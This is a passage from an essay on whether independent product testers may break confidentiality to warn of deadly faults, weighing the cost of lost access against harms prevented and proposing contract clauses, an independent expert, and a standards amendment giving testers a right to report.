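One objection to disclosure is that developers may stop admitting testers who break confidentiality, or show them less. This objection can be right even when the danger is serious. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tester does ten jobs a year, and each has a 5% chance of preventing a harm as bad as the overdoses. The tester then prevents 0.5 such harms a year on average. If a disclosure prevented one such harm but led every developer to shut the tester out for three years, and nobody replaced them, an average of 1.5 other harms would go unprevented. If only the offended client shut the tester out, and it had supplied one of the ten jobs each year, that figure would be 0.15. Whether the objection holds therefore depends on how the other developers react.

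Developers are less likely to feel betrayed if the tester told them about the exception to confidentiality before they signed. The contract could let the tester warn a competent authority of a danger of death or serious injury if the developer did not act within 48 hours. If the authority could not act in time, the tester could give the people at risk only the information they needed. The clause should set its own threshold for unlikely disasters, since a standard of "reasonably certain" harm would exclude most biological risks. A disclosure under this clause would not breach the agreement.

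The developer and tester might disagree about whether a danger is serious enough to disclose. Their contract could name an independent expert to decide within a day, which would also protect the developer from a tester who had misread the results. The expert would need to see the evidence and not depend on the developer for work.

A tester who asks for such a clause may lose the job to one who doesn't. American lawyers have less of this problem because every state has some form of the exception, so companies can't easily avoid it by hiring a different lawyer. Testers could get closer to that position by adding the exception to the AEF-1 standard. Gitau and colleagues' amendment would also help by giving testers a reporting right that developers couldn't negotiate away.

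Until then, a developer may refuse the clause. If it does, the tester should turn down any work that could reveal a deadly fault in a product people are already using, unless the law gives the tester the same right to warn. Accepting the work without that right would mean agreeing in advance to keep quiet about the kind of danger the tester was hired to find.
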